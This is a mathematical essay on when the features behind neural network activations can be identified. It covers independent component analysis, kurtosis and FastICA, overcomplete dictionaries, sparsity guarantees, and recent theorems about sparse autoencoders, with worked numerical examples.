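Suppose that a mixture of several features were a peak with positive kurtosis. The first bracket would have to be zero for every pair of features in the mixture, because otherwise a shift in one direction or the other would raise the kurtosis. All the products kᵢtᵢ would then be equal, and their common value would be the kurtosis of the mixture. Since that value is positive, every kᵢ in the mixture would be positive, and the δ² term would raise the kurtosis, so the mixture cannot be a peak. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative kurtosis. Every peak of the absolute kurtosis is therefore a feature direction, and the direction of every feature with non-zero kurtosis is a peak.

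For two independent features with excess kurtosis 47, each active on 2% of inputs, a projection at angle θ from the first feature has excess kurtosis 47(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from the first feature | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 47 |
| 15° | 1 | 41.1 |
| 30° | 1 | 29.4 |
| 45° | 1 | 23.5 |
| 60° | 1 | 29.4 |
| 90° | 1 | 47 |

PCA can use only the middle column, which is constant. The last column solves the example with two directions 60° apart, where whitening produced y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both coordinates have kurtosis 23.5, the lowest value in the table. Rotating by 45° to the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) in the whitened space raises the kurtosis to 47. Multiplying the two entries of this direction by √1.5 and √0.5 undoes the whitening and gives (√3/2, 1/2), which is exactly a₁.

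Textbooks often motivate ICA with the central limit theorem, which implies that sums of many independent variables look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that this comparison strictly holds only for variables with the same distribution. By the kurtosis formula, an equal mixture of n independent features, each with kurtosis k, has kurtosis k/n. An equal mixture of 47 sparse features, each with kurtosis 47, therefore has kurtosis 1 and is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian in a small sample.

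### FastICA

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja published in 1997, turns this criterion into an algorithm. Hyvärinen's own list of papers, *Publications by topic*, describes it as probably the most widely used ICA method. In the algorithm below, E now stands for the average over the sample.

1. Subtract the mean from every activation.
2. Whiten the data as before, with y = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx.
3. Choose a random direction v of length one.
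4. Replace v by E[y g(vᵀy)] − E[g′(vᵀy)] v, where g is the derivative of the chosen contrast function G.
5. Rescale v to length one, and go back to step 4 until the direction stops changing.
6. For each further feature, start again from step 3, and after every update remove the part of v that lies along directions already found.
7. Undo the whitening: UΛ^(1/2)v is the dictionary column that belongs to v.

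For kurtosis, G(z) = z⁴/4, and the update in step 4 becomes E[y(vᵀy)³] − 3v. Expanding this in terms of the features, with unlimited data, shows that each step changes the weight wⱼ to kⱼwⱼ³. This cubing makes the largest weight dominate quickly. For the two features above, a start at 30° from the first feature gives a weight ratio of 0.577. The next two ratios are 0.192 and 0.007, which correspond to angles of 10.9° and 0.4°, and after one more step the error is about 0.00002°. The algorithm needs no step size. A start at exactly 45° would stay there, but a random start practically never has that angle.

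Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because one extreme value can dominate an average of fourth powers. If a recording error produces one value at 20 standard deviations in a sample of 10,000, it adds 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian. *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* shows that almost any error function can be used to construct a contrast function, including ones that are robust to outliers. A common choice is G(z) = log cosh z, which grows like |z| for large values. The same error adds 0.002 to the average of log cosh z, which is 0.375 for a Gaussian.

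Miettinen (2017) presents such contrasts as approximations to negentropy, which measures how much lower a variable's entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Computing entropy directly would require estimating the whole density. The approximation uses the squared difference between the average of G for the projection and its average for a standard Gaussian. Kurtosis is the special case in which G is the fourth power. In the example with two sparse features, log cosh identifies the same directions as kurtosis.

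| Projection | Excess kurtosis | Average of log cosh | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto one feature | 47 | 0.128 | 0.141 |
| At 45° between the two | 23.5 | 0.171 | 0.198 |
| Gaussian, for comparison | 0 | 0.375 | 0.798 |

A robust contrast has a drawback when features are rare, because reducing the influence of extreme values also reduces the influence of the values a rare feature takes when it is active.

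Choosing log cosh amounts to guessing the density of the features. Forré shows that in the maximum-likelihood version of ICA, the corresponding g, tanh, is correct for features whose density is proportional to 1/cosh z, which has an excess kurtosis of 2. The algorithm can still find the correct solution when the guess is wrong, and Forré derives a condition for how far the assumed density can differ from the true one before that solution stops attracting the algorithm.

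The last column of the table, the average absolute value, connects ICA to sparse dictionary learning because an ℓ₁ penalty is proportional to it. If the dictionary is a rotation of whitened data and reconstruction is exact, the penalty is the only part of the loss that depends on the rotation, and here it is lowest on the feature directions. In this restricted setting, a sparsity penalty and a non-Gaussianity contrast select the same dictionary. A real SAE differs from this setting because its dictionary has more columns than dimensions and its loss trades off the penalty against reconstruction error.

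### Non-Gaussian features with zero kurtosis

The three-point feature with p = 1/6, scaled to variance 1, equals +√3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each and 0 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is zero. If all features are of this kind, every projection also has zero excess kurtosis, so a search based on kurtosis cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others. Comon's theorem still applies, because the features are not Gaussian.

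The information is in the sixth cumulant, which for a variable with mean zero and a symmetric distribution is E[s⁶] − 15E[s⁴]E[s²] + 30E[s²]³. For this feature it equals 9 − 45 + 30 = −6. A projection with weights wⱼ has sixth cumulant −6 Σ wⱼ⁶, which is −6 on a feature and −1.5 halfway between two. Log cosh also works. Its average is 0.357 on a feature and 0.371 halfway between two, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian. The differences are much smaller than those for the sparser features, so an algorithm would need more data to detect them.

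Using a higher cumulant does not solve the problem in general, because for any order r, some non-Gaussian distributions on finitely many points have the same moments as a Gaussian up to order r. The three-point feature is one example, with moments that match up to order five. Numerical analysts use such distributions to approximate Gaussian integrals. No fixed finite list of cumulants can therefore replace the requirement that the features be non-Gaussian. This matters little in practice for very sparse features, because their kurtosis is large.

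### When features are dependent or mixed nonlinearly

Independence is harder to justify than non-Gaussianity. The pair (s₁, s₂) from the introduction takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The two features are uncorrelated but exclude each other, as the topics of a sentence might. Their sum and difference take the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with equal probability, so they are independent, like two fair coin flips. ICA returns the sum and difference instead of the original features. After scaling to variance 1, the absolute kurtosis is 2 for the sum and difference and 1 for the original features.

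An ℓ₁ penalty, which rewards sparsity, gives the opposite result. It selects the original pair, because the average absolute values of that pair add up to 1.41, while those of the sum and difference add up to 2. Assuming independence and assuming sparsity therefore lead to different dictionaries when features exclude each other. We cannot tell from the activations alone which pair the network uses, because both pairs fit the data perfectly.

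Linearity matters just as much. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) reviews a construction by Darmois that produces independent outputs from any data with a smooth density. The first output is the fraction of the distribution of x₁ that lies below its observed value. The second is the same fraction for x₂, computed among the inputs that share the observed value of x₁, and so on. The outputs are independent and uniform even if the original features were dependent. So when the features combine through an unknown nonlinear function, independent outputs are not evidence that a method has found the features. An SAE has a nonlinear encoder but models activations as a linear combination of columns, so this objection applies to it only if the activations depart from the linear model.

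### Gaussian noise

Comon's theorem assumes no noise. Suppose instead that x = As + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix and is independent of the features. This noise changes the covariance of the activations but not their higher-order cumulants. Forré proves that the dictionary is still identifiable up to order, sign and scale if the features are independent and non-Gaussian. Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian feature, but this result allows none, because a Gaussian feature cannot be distinguished from noise along its direction.

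With linearly independent columns, the distributions of the features are identifiable only up to added Gaussian noise. For example, if a feature equals +1 or −1 and there is Gaussian noise along its direction, a feature that includes this noise would produce the same activations. Forré removes this ambiguity by requiring that no independent Gaussian part can be split off from any feature, a property he calls "Gaussian-free". The covariance of the noise is then also identifiable, as are the distributions of the features up to order, scale and a constant shift. Sparse features satisfy this requirement because they have a positive probability of being exactly zero, and an independent Gaussian part would spread that probability over a continuous range of values. Features that are never negative also qualify, whether sparse or not.

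Noise harms the standard algorithm more than it harms identifiability. Adding noise of variance 0.5 in each dimension to the two features 60° apart changes the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 1. Whitening with this matrix leaves the feature directions 78° apart instead of 90°, but an algorithm that looks for a rotation can only return directions that are orthogonal in the whitened space. The orthogonal pair with the largest total kurtosis corresponds to original directions 35° above and below the horizontal axis, instead of the true 30°. More data does not remove this error, but subtracting the noise covariance before whitening would, if that covariance were known. The theorem also covers only Gaussian noise, and there is no general reason for the ε of real activations to be Gaussian.

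### Time order and changing variances

Non-Gaussianity is one of three sources of information about the dictionary. The other two are correlations over time and changes in variance, and both work with covariances alone, even for Gaussian features. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that Jean-François Cardoso called these sources the "three easy routes" to linear ICA.

The method based on lagged covariances, described earlier, works only if the features have different autocorrelations (correlations with their own past). Suppose a feature for French text has an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one token to the next, because a French token is usually followed by another, and a feature for dogs has one of 0.1. For the whitened coordinates (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, the matrix of covariances with the previous token has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and its eigenvectors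 are the two diagonals, which are the feature directions.

If two features have the same autocorrelation at one lag, another lag may separate them, but features whose autocorrelations match at every lag stay mixed. Hyvärinen and colleagues, discussing a nonlinear relative of this method, call the requirement of distinct autocorrelations "rather unrealistic in many cases". It becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. Among 768 features, at least two must have autocorrelations within 0.003 of each other at any given lag, because all the values lie between −1 and 1. Comon's theorem has no such requirement. It also holds when successive observations are dependent. Forré notes that this dependence affects only how fast sample averages converge, provided that they do converge.

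Changing variances help in a similar way. Suppose that the same dictionary generates two collections of activations, that the features are uncorrelated within each, and that their variances differ between the two. The covariance matrices are AD₁Aᵀ and AD₂Aᵀ with diagonal D₁ and D₂, and multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

AD₂D₁⁻¹A⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of A, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the variances. If the ratios differ, the columns are unique up to order, sign and scale.

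The two feature directions 60° apart illustrate this. In one collection both features have variance 1, and in the other the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. As shown earlier, PCA doesn't recover the directions from either collection alone. The product of the second collection's covariance matrix and the inverse of the first's has rows (2.5, 2.60) and (0.87, 2.5). Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the eigenvector for 4 points along (√3, 1), the direction of a₁.

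Statistics beyond the covariance are therefore needed when the samples are independent draws from a single distribution, or when an analyst treats them that way by ignoring their order and origin. Recovering the features can still be possible when the origin is ignored. Suppose that both features in the last example are Gaussian within each collection, and that an analyst pools equal numbers of activations from the two collections without labels. The pooled data have only one covariance matrix, which leaves the rotation undetermined. But the first feature is now a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1 and 4, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.08. The second feature is still Gaussian and independent of the first, so the pooled data satisfy Comon's condition and ICA can recover both features.

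## When there are more features than dimensions

Comon's theorem covers a square, invertible dictionary. Under superposition, the dictionary A has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse and no matrix W can turn the activations back into independent features. Checking a candidate W's outputs for independence is therefore no longer a usable test. The feature directions can still be identifiable. One guarantee relies on the features being independent and non-Gaussian, and another relies on few features being active at once, whether or not they are independent.

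### Three features in a plane

Place three independent features of variance 1 in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The sum a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + a₃a₃ᵀ is 1.5 times the identity, so the variance is 1.5 in every direction. Rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. The matrix also does not determine the number of features, because two features of variance 1.5 along the axes would produce the same matrix.

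Now project the activations onto a direction at angle θ from a₁. If the features have the same distribution, the two cumulant rules give the projection's cumulant of order r as κᵣ times the sum of cosʳ over the angles θ, θ − 120° and θ − 240°. The sums are

Σ cos² = 3/2,
Σ cos³ = (3/4) cos 3θ,
Σ cos⁴ = 9/8,
Σ cos⁶ = (30 + 3 cos 6θ)/32.

The pattern follows from writing cosʳ θ as a sum of waves cos pθ, where p is at most r and has the same parity as r. Adding three copies shifted by 120° cancels every wave except those with p divisible by 3. Orders two and four contain only waves with p = 0, 2 or 4, so only the constant remains. Order three has a wave with p = 3 and order six has one with p = 6, and these do not cancel.

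| Angle from a₁ | Σ cos² | Σ cos³ | Σ cos⁴ | Σ cos⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (along a₁) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.031 |
| 15° | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.125 | 0.938 |
| 30° | 1.5 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.844 |
| 45° | 1.5 | −0.53 | 1.125 | 0.938 |
| 60° (opposite a₃) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 1.031 |

If each feature has an excess kurtosis of 47, every projection has an excess kurtosis of 23.5, so FastICA with the kurtosis contrast has no maximum to find. Other algorithms that use only fourth cumulants would fail too, because all the fourth cumulants are the same for the true dictionary and any rotated copy. The odd cumulants of symmetric features are zero, so the sixth cumulants are the first that can be used to identify the directions. For the symmetric three-point feature with p = 0.01, the sixth cumulant is 1,780. The sixth cumulant of a projection is 1,836 along a feature and 1,502 halfway between two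 feature lines.

Features that are never negative are easier to identify. Their third cumulant is generally non-zero, and the third-order sum is positive along each feature and negative in the opposite direction, so it shows both the line each feature lies on and which way it points along that line.

Searching for the sparsest projection worked for a rotation of whitened data, but it can fail here. When the features are rare, the average absolute value of a projection is nearly proportional to Σ |cos|, summed over the angles between the projection and each feature. The sum is 2 along a feature and 1.73 at 30° from it, so minimizing it picks the wrong directions. The projection at 30° is perpendicular to a₂ and responds equally strongly, with opposite signs, to the other two features. No projection can isolate one feature, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to the other two.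 With more features than dimensions, a method has to fit a sum of feature directions to the data.

### What independence guarantees

Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen proved in 2004 that an overcomplete dictionary with independent, non-Gaussian features is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns are parallel. The three features above meet this condition, even if their fourth cumulants give little help in identifying them.

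For the features to be identifiable, no two columns can be parallel. If a₂ = ca₁, then a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = a₁(s₁ + cs₂), and a single feature with the value s₁ + cs₂ explains the data equally well. Opposite directions count as parallel, so the pairs of exact opposites that Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learned violate the condition, although they are the simplest form of superposition. The activation s₁ − s₂ could come from two features that are never negative or from one feature that takes both signs, and an analyst can prefer the two-feature account only by assuming that features are never negative.

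A short argument shows why non-parallel columns suffice when all moments exist. Suppose that a second dictionary B, with non-Gaussian features uⱼ and no parallel columns, gives the same distribution of activations. The cumulants of every projection must then agree:

Σⱼ κᵣ(sⱼ)(v·aⱼ)ʳ = Σⱼ κᵣ(uⱼ)(v·bⱼ)ʳ for every direction v.

Suppose also that b₁ is parallel to no column of A. The columns of two n-column dictionaries lie along at most 2n different lines, and the functions (v·a)ʳ for these lines are linearly independent when r is at least 2n − 1. For such r, the two sides can agree only if κᵣ(u₁) = 0. The feature u₁ then has finitely many non-zero cumulants, so by Marcinkiewicz's theorem it is Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. In the three-feature example, 2n − 1 is 5. At order four, the six functions for the true and the rotated directions lie in a five-dimensional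 space, so they are linearly dependent and the two dictionaries may agree.

This proof uses statistics of arbitrarily high order, which are impractical to estimate. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, give an algorithm that uses a fixed order and recovers the columns from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem. They believe it is the first algorithm with such a guarantee when there are more features than dimensions. In one version, the features must differ from Gaussians at order five or above, and the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ must be linearly independent. Up to m(m + 1)/2 features can satisfy the second condition, which is 3 in a plane and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. The algorithm tolerates Gaussian noise of unknown covariance. If the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are not independent but no two columns are parallel, some higher tensor powers of the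 columns are independent, but the required sample size grows with the order.

The fourth-order column in the table is flat partly because the data are two-dimensional. Three directions and three fourth cumulants make six unknowns, but the fourth cumulants of two-dimensional data supply only five equations. In higher dimensions, the number of equations grows much faster than the number of unknowns. Wang and Seigal use a result showing that the fourth cumulants determine a generic set of directions as long as the number of features is below about (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/24, apart from a few small exceptions. "Generic" means that the result fails only for a set of dictionaries with zero volume. For 768 dimensions, the limit is about 19 million features, though the calculation would involve about 15 billion distinct cumulants.

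The feature directions in a trained network need not be generic. If three equally distributed, symmetric features of a 768-dimensional layer lay 120° apart in one plane, rotating all three together within that plane would change neither the covariance nor any fourth cumulant of the activations. Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in regular polygons of this kind in their toy networks. A theorem about almost all dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence about the dictionaries that networks learn than it sounds.

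### One Gaussian feature

Two Gaussian features always prevent identifiability, but a single one does not if the dictionary is square. Wang and Seigal settle the overcomplete case with one Gaussian feature, where identifiability depends on the feature directions.

If one of the n features is Gaussian, its cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher-order cumulants identify only the other n − 1 columns of the dictionary. The Gaussian feature's column g adds a term proportional to ggᵀ to the covariance matrix, which also contains terms from the other features. Those other terms are not known exactly, because a non-Gaussian feature may contain a Gaussian part that changes its variance but not its higher cumulants. Wang and Seigal prove that a dictionary without parallel columns can still be identified with one Gaussian feature if and only if no matrix bbᵀ is a linear combination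 of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, where the aⱼ are the dictionary's columns and b is not parallel to any of them.

Their smallest counterexample has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The direction b = (1, 2) satisfies

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ,

so the condition fails. To see the ambiguity directly, take two independent non-Gaussian variables s₁ and s₂ and two standard Gaussians g₁ and g₂. The features s₁, s₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂ are independent, and with the three columns above they give the activation

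(s₁ + g₁ + g₂, s₂ + 2g₂).

The features s₁ + g₁, s₂ and g₂ give exactly the same activation with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The Gaussian feature has changed direction, and a Gaussian part has moved from one of the other two features to the other. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs cannot contain a Gaussian part, so this construction applies to approximately sparse features but not to strictly sparse ones.

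A generic dictionary of n features in m dimensions is identifiable even if one feature is Gaussian, provided n is at most m(m − 1)/2 or there are four features in three dimensions. This no longer holds when n exceeds m(m − 1)/2 + 1. In 768 dimensions, m(m − 1)/2 is 294,528. The same limit applies to a result about estimation. If one feature is Gaussian, the others have non-zero fourth cumulants, and n is at most m(m − 1)/2, then the second and fourth cumulants suffice to recover a generic dictionary. The proof decomposes the fourth cumulants into the n − 1 non-Gaussian directions, which requires n − 1 ≤ m(m − 1)/2, and then searches the covariance for the remaining direction. Three features in a plane fall outside this range, since m(m − 1)/2 is 1 when m = 2.

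### Feature values remain uncertain

Knowing the dictionary A is enough to recover the feature values when A is square and invertible, because s = A⁻¹x, but not when A is overcomplete. In the three-feature example, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so adding the same number t to all three features doesn't change the activation. The activation (1, 0) is consistent with the feature values (1, 0, 0), with (0, −1, −1), and in general with (1 + t, t, t) for any t. If A has rank m, then n − m numbers remain free, and neither more data nor a better estimate of A determines them. *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (Eriksson, 2004) therefore treats identifying the dictionary, separating the features and determining their distributions as three problems, each with its own conditions.

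The distribution of the features makes some explanations of an activation much more likely than others. Suppose the features are independent, each equal to +a or −a with probability 0.01 each and zero otherwise, and we observe the activation a · a₁. Only the values (a, 0, 0) and (0, −a, −a) can produce it. The first combination has probability 0.01 × 0.98² and the second 0.01² × 0.98, so the odds are 98 to 1 in favour of a single active feature. If each sign instead had probability 0.1, the odds would drop to 8 to 1. Sparsity therefore matters even after the dictionary is known, because it lets us make a good guess at feature values that the activation alone doesn't determine.

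### What sparsity guarantees without independence

The second guarantee does not require the features to be independent. It assumes that at most K features are active on any input, but nothing about which ones tend to occur together. For the feature values to be determined once A is known, two different lists with at most K non-zero entries must never give the same activation. The difference of two such lists has at most 2K non-zero entries, so this holds exactly when every set of 2K columns of A is linearly independent. This is called the spark condition, because the spark of a matrix is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, and the condition requires it to exceed 2K. The three directions in the plane have spark 3, so they satisfy the condition for K = 1, when all activations lie on three lines, but not for K = 2.

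Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition also makes the dictionary itself unique, given enough suitably varied activations. Suppose that for each of the C(n, K) ways to choose K features out of n, we have K · C(n, K) activations in which exactly those features are active, and any K of these activations are linearly independent. Then any dictionary with n columns that represents all the data using at most K active columns per activation has the same columns as the original, up to order and scaling.

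1. Take the K · C(n, K) activations that belong to one set of K features. B offers only C(n, K) sets of columns to explain them, so at least K of the activations must use the same set.
2. Those K activations span the K-dimensional subspace of the original features. The chosen columns of B therefore span the same subspace.
3. This holds for every set of K features, so the subspaces of A and B match up. Where subspaces intersect, they expose single columns. For K = 2, the plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃ in the line of a₁.
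4. The columns of B are therefore those of A, up to order and scale, and the spark condition then fixes the feature values.

The argument does not use probability or independence, so it also covers the earlier pair of mutually exclusive features, which ICA replaced with their sum and difference. With K = 1, only the original pair is allowed.

The price is the number of activations, K · C(n, K)². Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduce it by noticing that not every set of K features has to occur. If the features are arranged in a circle, the n sets of K neighbours are enough, and the total falls to

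N = n(K − 1) · C(n, K) + n.

For n = 4 and K = 2, the formula gives 4 × 1 × 6 + 4 = 28 activations, compared with 72 in the earlier theorem. Each of the four neighbouring pairs needs seven activations because B has six possible pairs of columns, so at least two of the seven must share a pair. The spark condition with K = 2 requires at least four dimensions, so this case still has as many dimensions as features. Adding a fifth feature in the same four dimensions raises the count to 55.

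For a realistic SAE, the formula gives an impractically large N. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations. Their SAEs have 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions, and keep 32 of them active. If the network had the same numbers of total and active features, C(n, K) would be about 10¹⁰⁵ and N about 10¹¹¹. The spark condition is easy to meet here, since Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every dictionary satisfies it if m is at least 2K, which is only 64. However, checking whether a given dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard.

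The count is huge because the proof rules out every alternative dictionary by a counting argument. Nobody has shown that so much data is necessary. For square dictionaries, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) replaces the combinatorial count with one of order n³/(n − K)², if the activations are well spread over the possible subspaces. The paper also shows that how the activations are spread matters as much as how many there are. With three features, two active at a time, nine activations split evenly among the three planes can have two valid dictionaries, while nine split four, three and two have only one.

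Garfinkle and Hillar also show that if the noise on every activation is below a bound, the error in the recovered columns is at most proportional to the noise. If the learned dictionary has more columns than there are features, it is still guaranteed to contain part of the true dictionary. With the circular arrangement, each surplus column can reduce the number of guaranteed columns by up to K − 1, so for K = 32 the guarantee quickly disappears as columns are added.

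They do not require the features to be independent, but they do require that, for each feature, the sets of active features that contain it have no other feature in common. Suppose that "mentions a dog" never occurs without "mentions an animal". Every set that contains the dog feature then also contains the animal feature, so the condition fails. We could replace the dog direction with the dog direction plus any multiple of the animal direction, adjust the animal feature's values, and explain the data with no more active features than before.

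Exact sparsity is a strong assumption too. If features are independent and each is active on 2% of inputs, many will occasionally be active at once, and a theorem that requires at most K active features on every input then does not apply. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, call it unrealistic to demand that every training example be ideally sparse. They instead study ℓ₁ minimisation with features that are zero at random and otherwise Gaussian. For a square dictionary whose columns are not too close to parallel, they prove that about a constant times n log n activations are enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum. The result does not rule out other minima or cover more features than dimensions.

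### The ℓ₁ penalty as a Laplace prior

The two guarantees start from different assumptions, but the methods behind them optimise closely related quantities. Give each feature the Laplace density

p(s) = (1/2b) exp(−|s|/b),

which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. Let the features be independent, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each entry of the activation. For given values of x and s, the negative logarithm of their joint density is

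‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) + (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)/b + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the loss of sparse dictionary learning, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of absolute values, with λ = 2σ²/b. The s that minimizes this loss is the most probable list of feature values. λ increases with the noise in the activations and decreases with the typical size of a feature. If feature values cannot be negative, as in an SAE with a ReLU, the corresponding prior is exponential. The penalty is a sum over features because the prior is a product of separate densities, so the method assumes that the features are independent and does not test this.

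With a square dictionary and no noise, only one list of feature values can produce x, namely s = Wx with W = A⁻¹. Setting b = 1 and writing wⱼ for the rows of W, the density of x satisfies

log p(x) = −(|w₁x| + … + |wₙx|) + log |det W| + constant.

Maximum-likelihood ICA with an assumed Laplace density for the features maximises the average of this expression, so sparse coding and ICA share a likelihood in the square case. The determinant keeps W from shrinking to zero, which dictionary learning prevents by fixing the length of the columns. The two methods are equivalent when the dictionary is orthogonal and the data are whitened, because the determinant is then constant. Otherwise ℓ₁ dictionary learning omits the determinant term, and it can favour a different dictionary when features are dense and their directions are close together. In Gribonval and Schnass's two-dimensional simulations,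 errors were rare for sparse data as long as the cosine between the two directions was below the proportion of zeros, so features 60° apart would need to be zero on more than about half the inputs.

When there are more features than dimensions, the density of x is an integral over all feature values that could have produced it. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997) extended Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to this probabilistic setting in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. They learn an overcomplete dictionary using a Laplace prior and present the method as a generalisation of ICA. They stress that the code is a nonlinear function of the data even though the model is linear. Ordinary ℓ₁ dictionary learning approximates the integral using only the most probable feature values.

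In the three-feature example, the simplified criterion identifies the true dictionary. Suppose only a₁ is active, with the value 1. The true dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly using coefficients with an ℓ₁ norm of 1. A dictionary turned by 30° needs two columns with coefficients of size 0.577 each, which gives an ℓ₁ norm of 1.155. More generally, because the columns have length one, the triangle inequality implies that the ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients in an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the activation, with equality only if the activation lies along a column. When one feature is active at a time, the ℓ₁ criterion therefore selects the true directions, including those that kurtosis could not find.

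The Laplace prior still poorly describes a feature that is zero on 98% of inputs, because a Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero. One consequence is the shrinkage mentioned in the introduction. For a single active feature with value s > λ/2, the loss (s − z)² + λz is smallest at z = s − λ/2, so the method underestimates every such feature by λ/2.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

An SAE computes its code in one pass instead of searching for the most probable code, so the uniqueness theorems above do not apply to it directly.

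Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove both an identifiability theorem and a recovery theorem for a training algorithm. They assume no probability distribution for the features and do not require their number to be known. The activations must have these properties:

- features are never negative, and at most K are active on an input, where K stays fixed as the number n of features grows;
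- a feature that is active has, on average, a value well above zero;
- of the inputs on which one feature is active, any other given feature is active on a share far below 1/√n;
- the cosine between any two feature directions is close to zero.

If the true dictionary satisfies these conditions, any other dictionary that satisfies them either approximately matches it, up to order and scale, or splits some of its features into several finer ones. In a split, a positive combination of the finer columns points along the original direction. The proof constructs a linear combination of activations that isolates each feature, which is close to averaging all the activations on which a feature such as "dog" is active. Each other feature contributes to few of these activations, and the contributions point in many different directions, so they nearly cancel and leave approximately the dog direction.

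The third condition is the doubtful one for language. With 24,576 features, 1/√n is 0.6%. The animal feature would have to be active on far fewer than 0.6% of the inputs where the dog feature is active, but we would expect it to be active on nearly all of them. A hierarchy of concepts therefore violates the condition, which independent sparse features satisfy easily. The theorem also compares the true dictionary only with alternatives that satisfy the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out a dictionary whose columns are often active together.

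For recovery by training, Chen and colleagues simplify the SAE considerably. They draw the feature directions at random from a Gaussian distribution, fix a negative bias, use a smooth version of the ReLU and scale the output down so far that the latents no longer influence one another. Each latent's weight vector w then moves in the direction of a weighted sum of activations,

Σ φ(w·x) x,

where φ is close to zero unless w·x exceeds a threshold, and the algorithm rescales w to length one. FastICA's update has almost the same form, with an additional correction term. A threshold depends on cumulants of all orders, so it can succeed where kurtosis is flat. In the plane, if the features are one-sided and one at a time is active with a fixed size, a latent that starts near enough to a₁ and has a suitable threshold responds only to a₁ and moves onto it in a single large step.

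Under the theorem, with high probability, every feature acquires a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 after a constant number of steps. This requires features of comparable frequency, a bias within a certain range, and a very wide SAE. If each latent is active on a fraction p of inputs and an input's K features all have equal size, the SAE needs about n/pᴷ latents. For p = 0.01 and K = 3, that is a million latents per feature. Chen and colleagues report that a few latents per feature were enough in their simulations, and attribute the gap to the interaction between latents, which the proof removes. Once one latent in a real SAE has learned a feature, that feature no longer remains in the reconstruction error for other latents to learn.

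Cui and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a different model. Their SAE has no bias and no ℓ₁ penalty, and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. The features are independent, never negative, and arranged so that no two directions have a positive inner product, as in the opposite pairs and polygons of toy networks. In this setting they derive that the optimal latents point along the true features, but the latents' values are wrong. With the three directions at 120° and the feature values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which shrinks the first feature and loses the other two.

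No method could be guaranteed to recover the right values here, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives exactly the same activation. The SAE doesn't return that simpler explanation either. Its reconstruction error can also be small when its feature values are far off. The squared error is 0.03 for the activation but 0.50 for the feature values, because most of the error in the values lies along (1, 1, 1), which the dictionary maps to zero.

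The two papers are compatible because Chen and colleagues prove recovery of directions, while Cui and colleagues describe failures to recover feature values. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery, including values, only in the limit where each feature is almost never active. An activation then contains at most one feature, and the ReLU sets the other latents to zero because their inputs are non-positive.

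Their optimality theorem needs a restriction for SAEs with a plain ReLU. Without a penalty, four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every point of the plane exactly, whatever the features are. The three feature directions leave an error when two features are active, so they are not optimal when the SAE has four or more latents. The same construction works in m dimensions with 2m or more latents. Uniqueness in the sparse limit can also fail. If there are four features and they point in the four directions above, the four latents can be rotated together by any angle and still reconstruct the data equally well. An ℓ₁ penalty or a small fixed number of active latents disfavors such codes, and SAEs for language models usually have one or the other.

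The assumption about inner products also limits the theory to far less superposition than people attribute to language models. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. The SAEs that Cui and colleagues train on Pythia-160M have 16 times as many latents.

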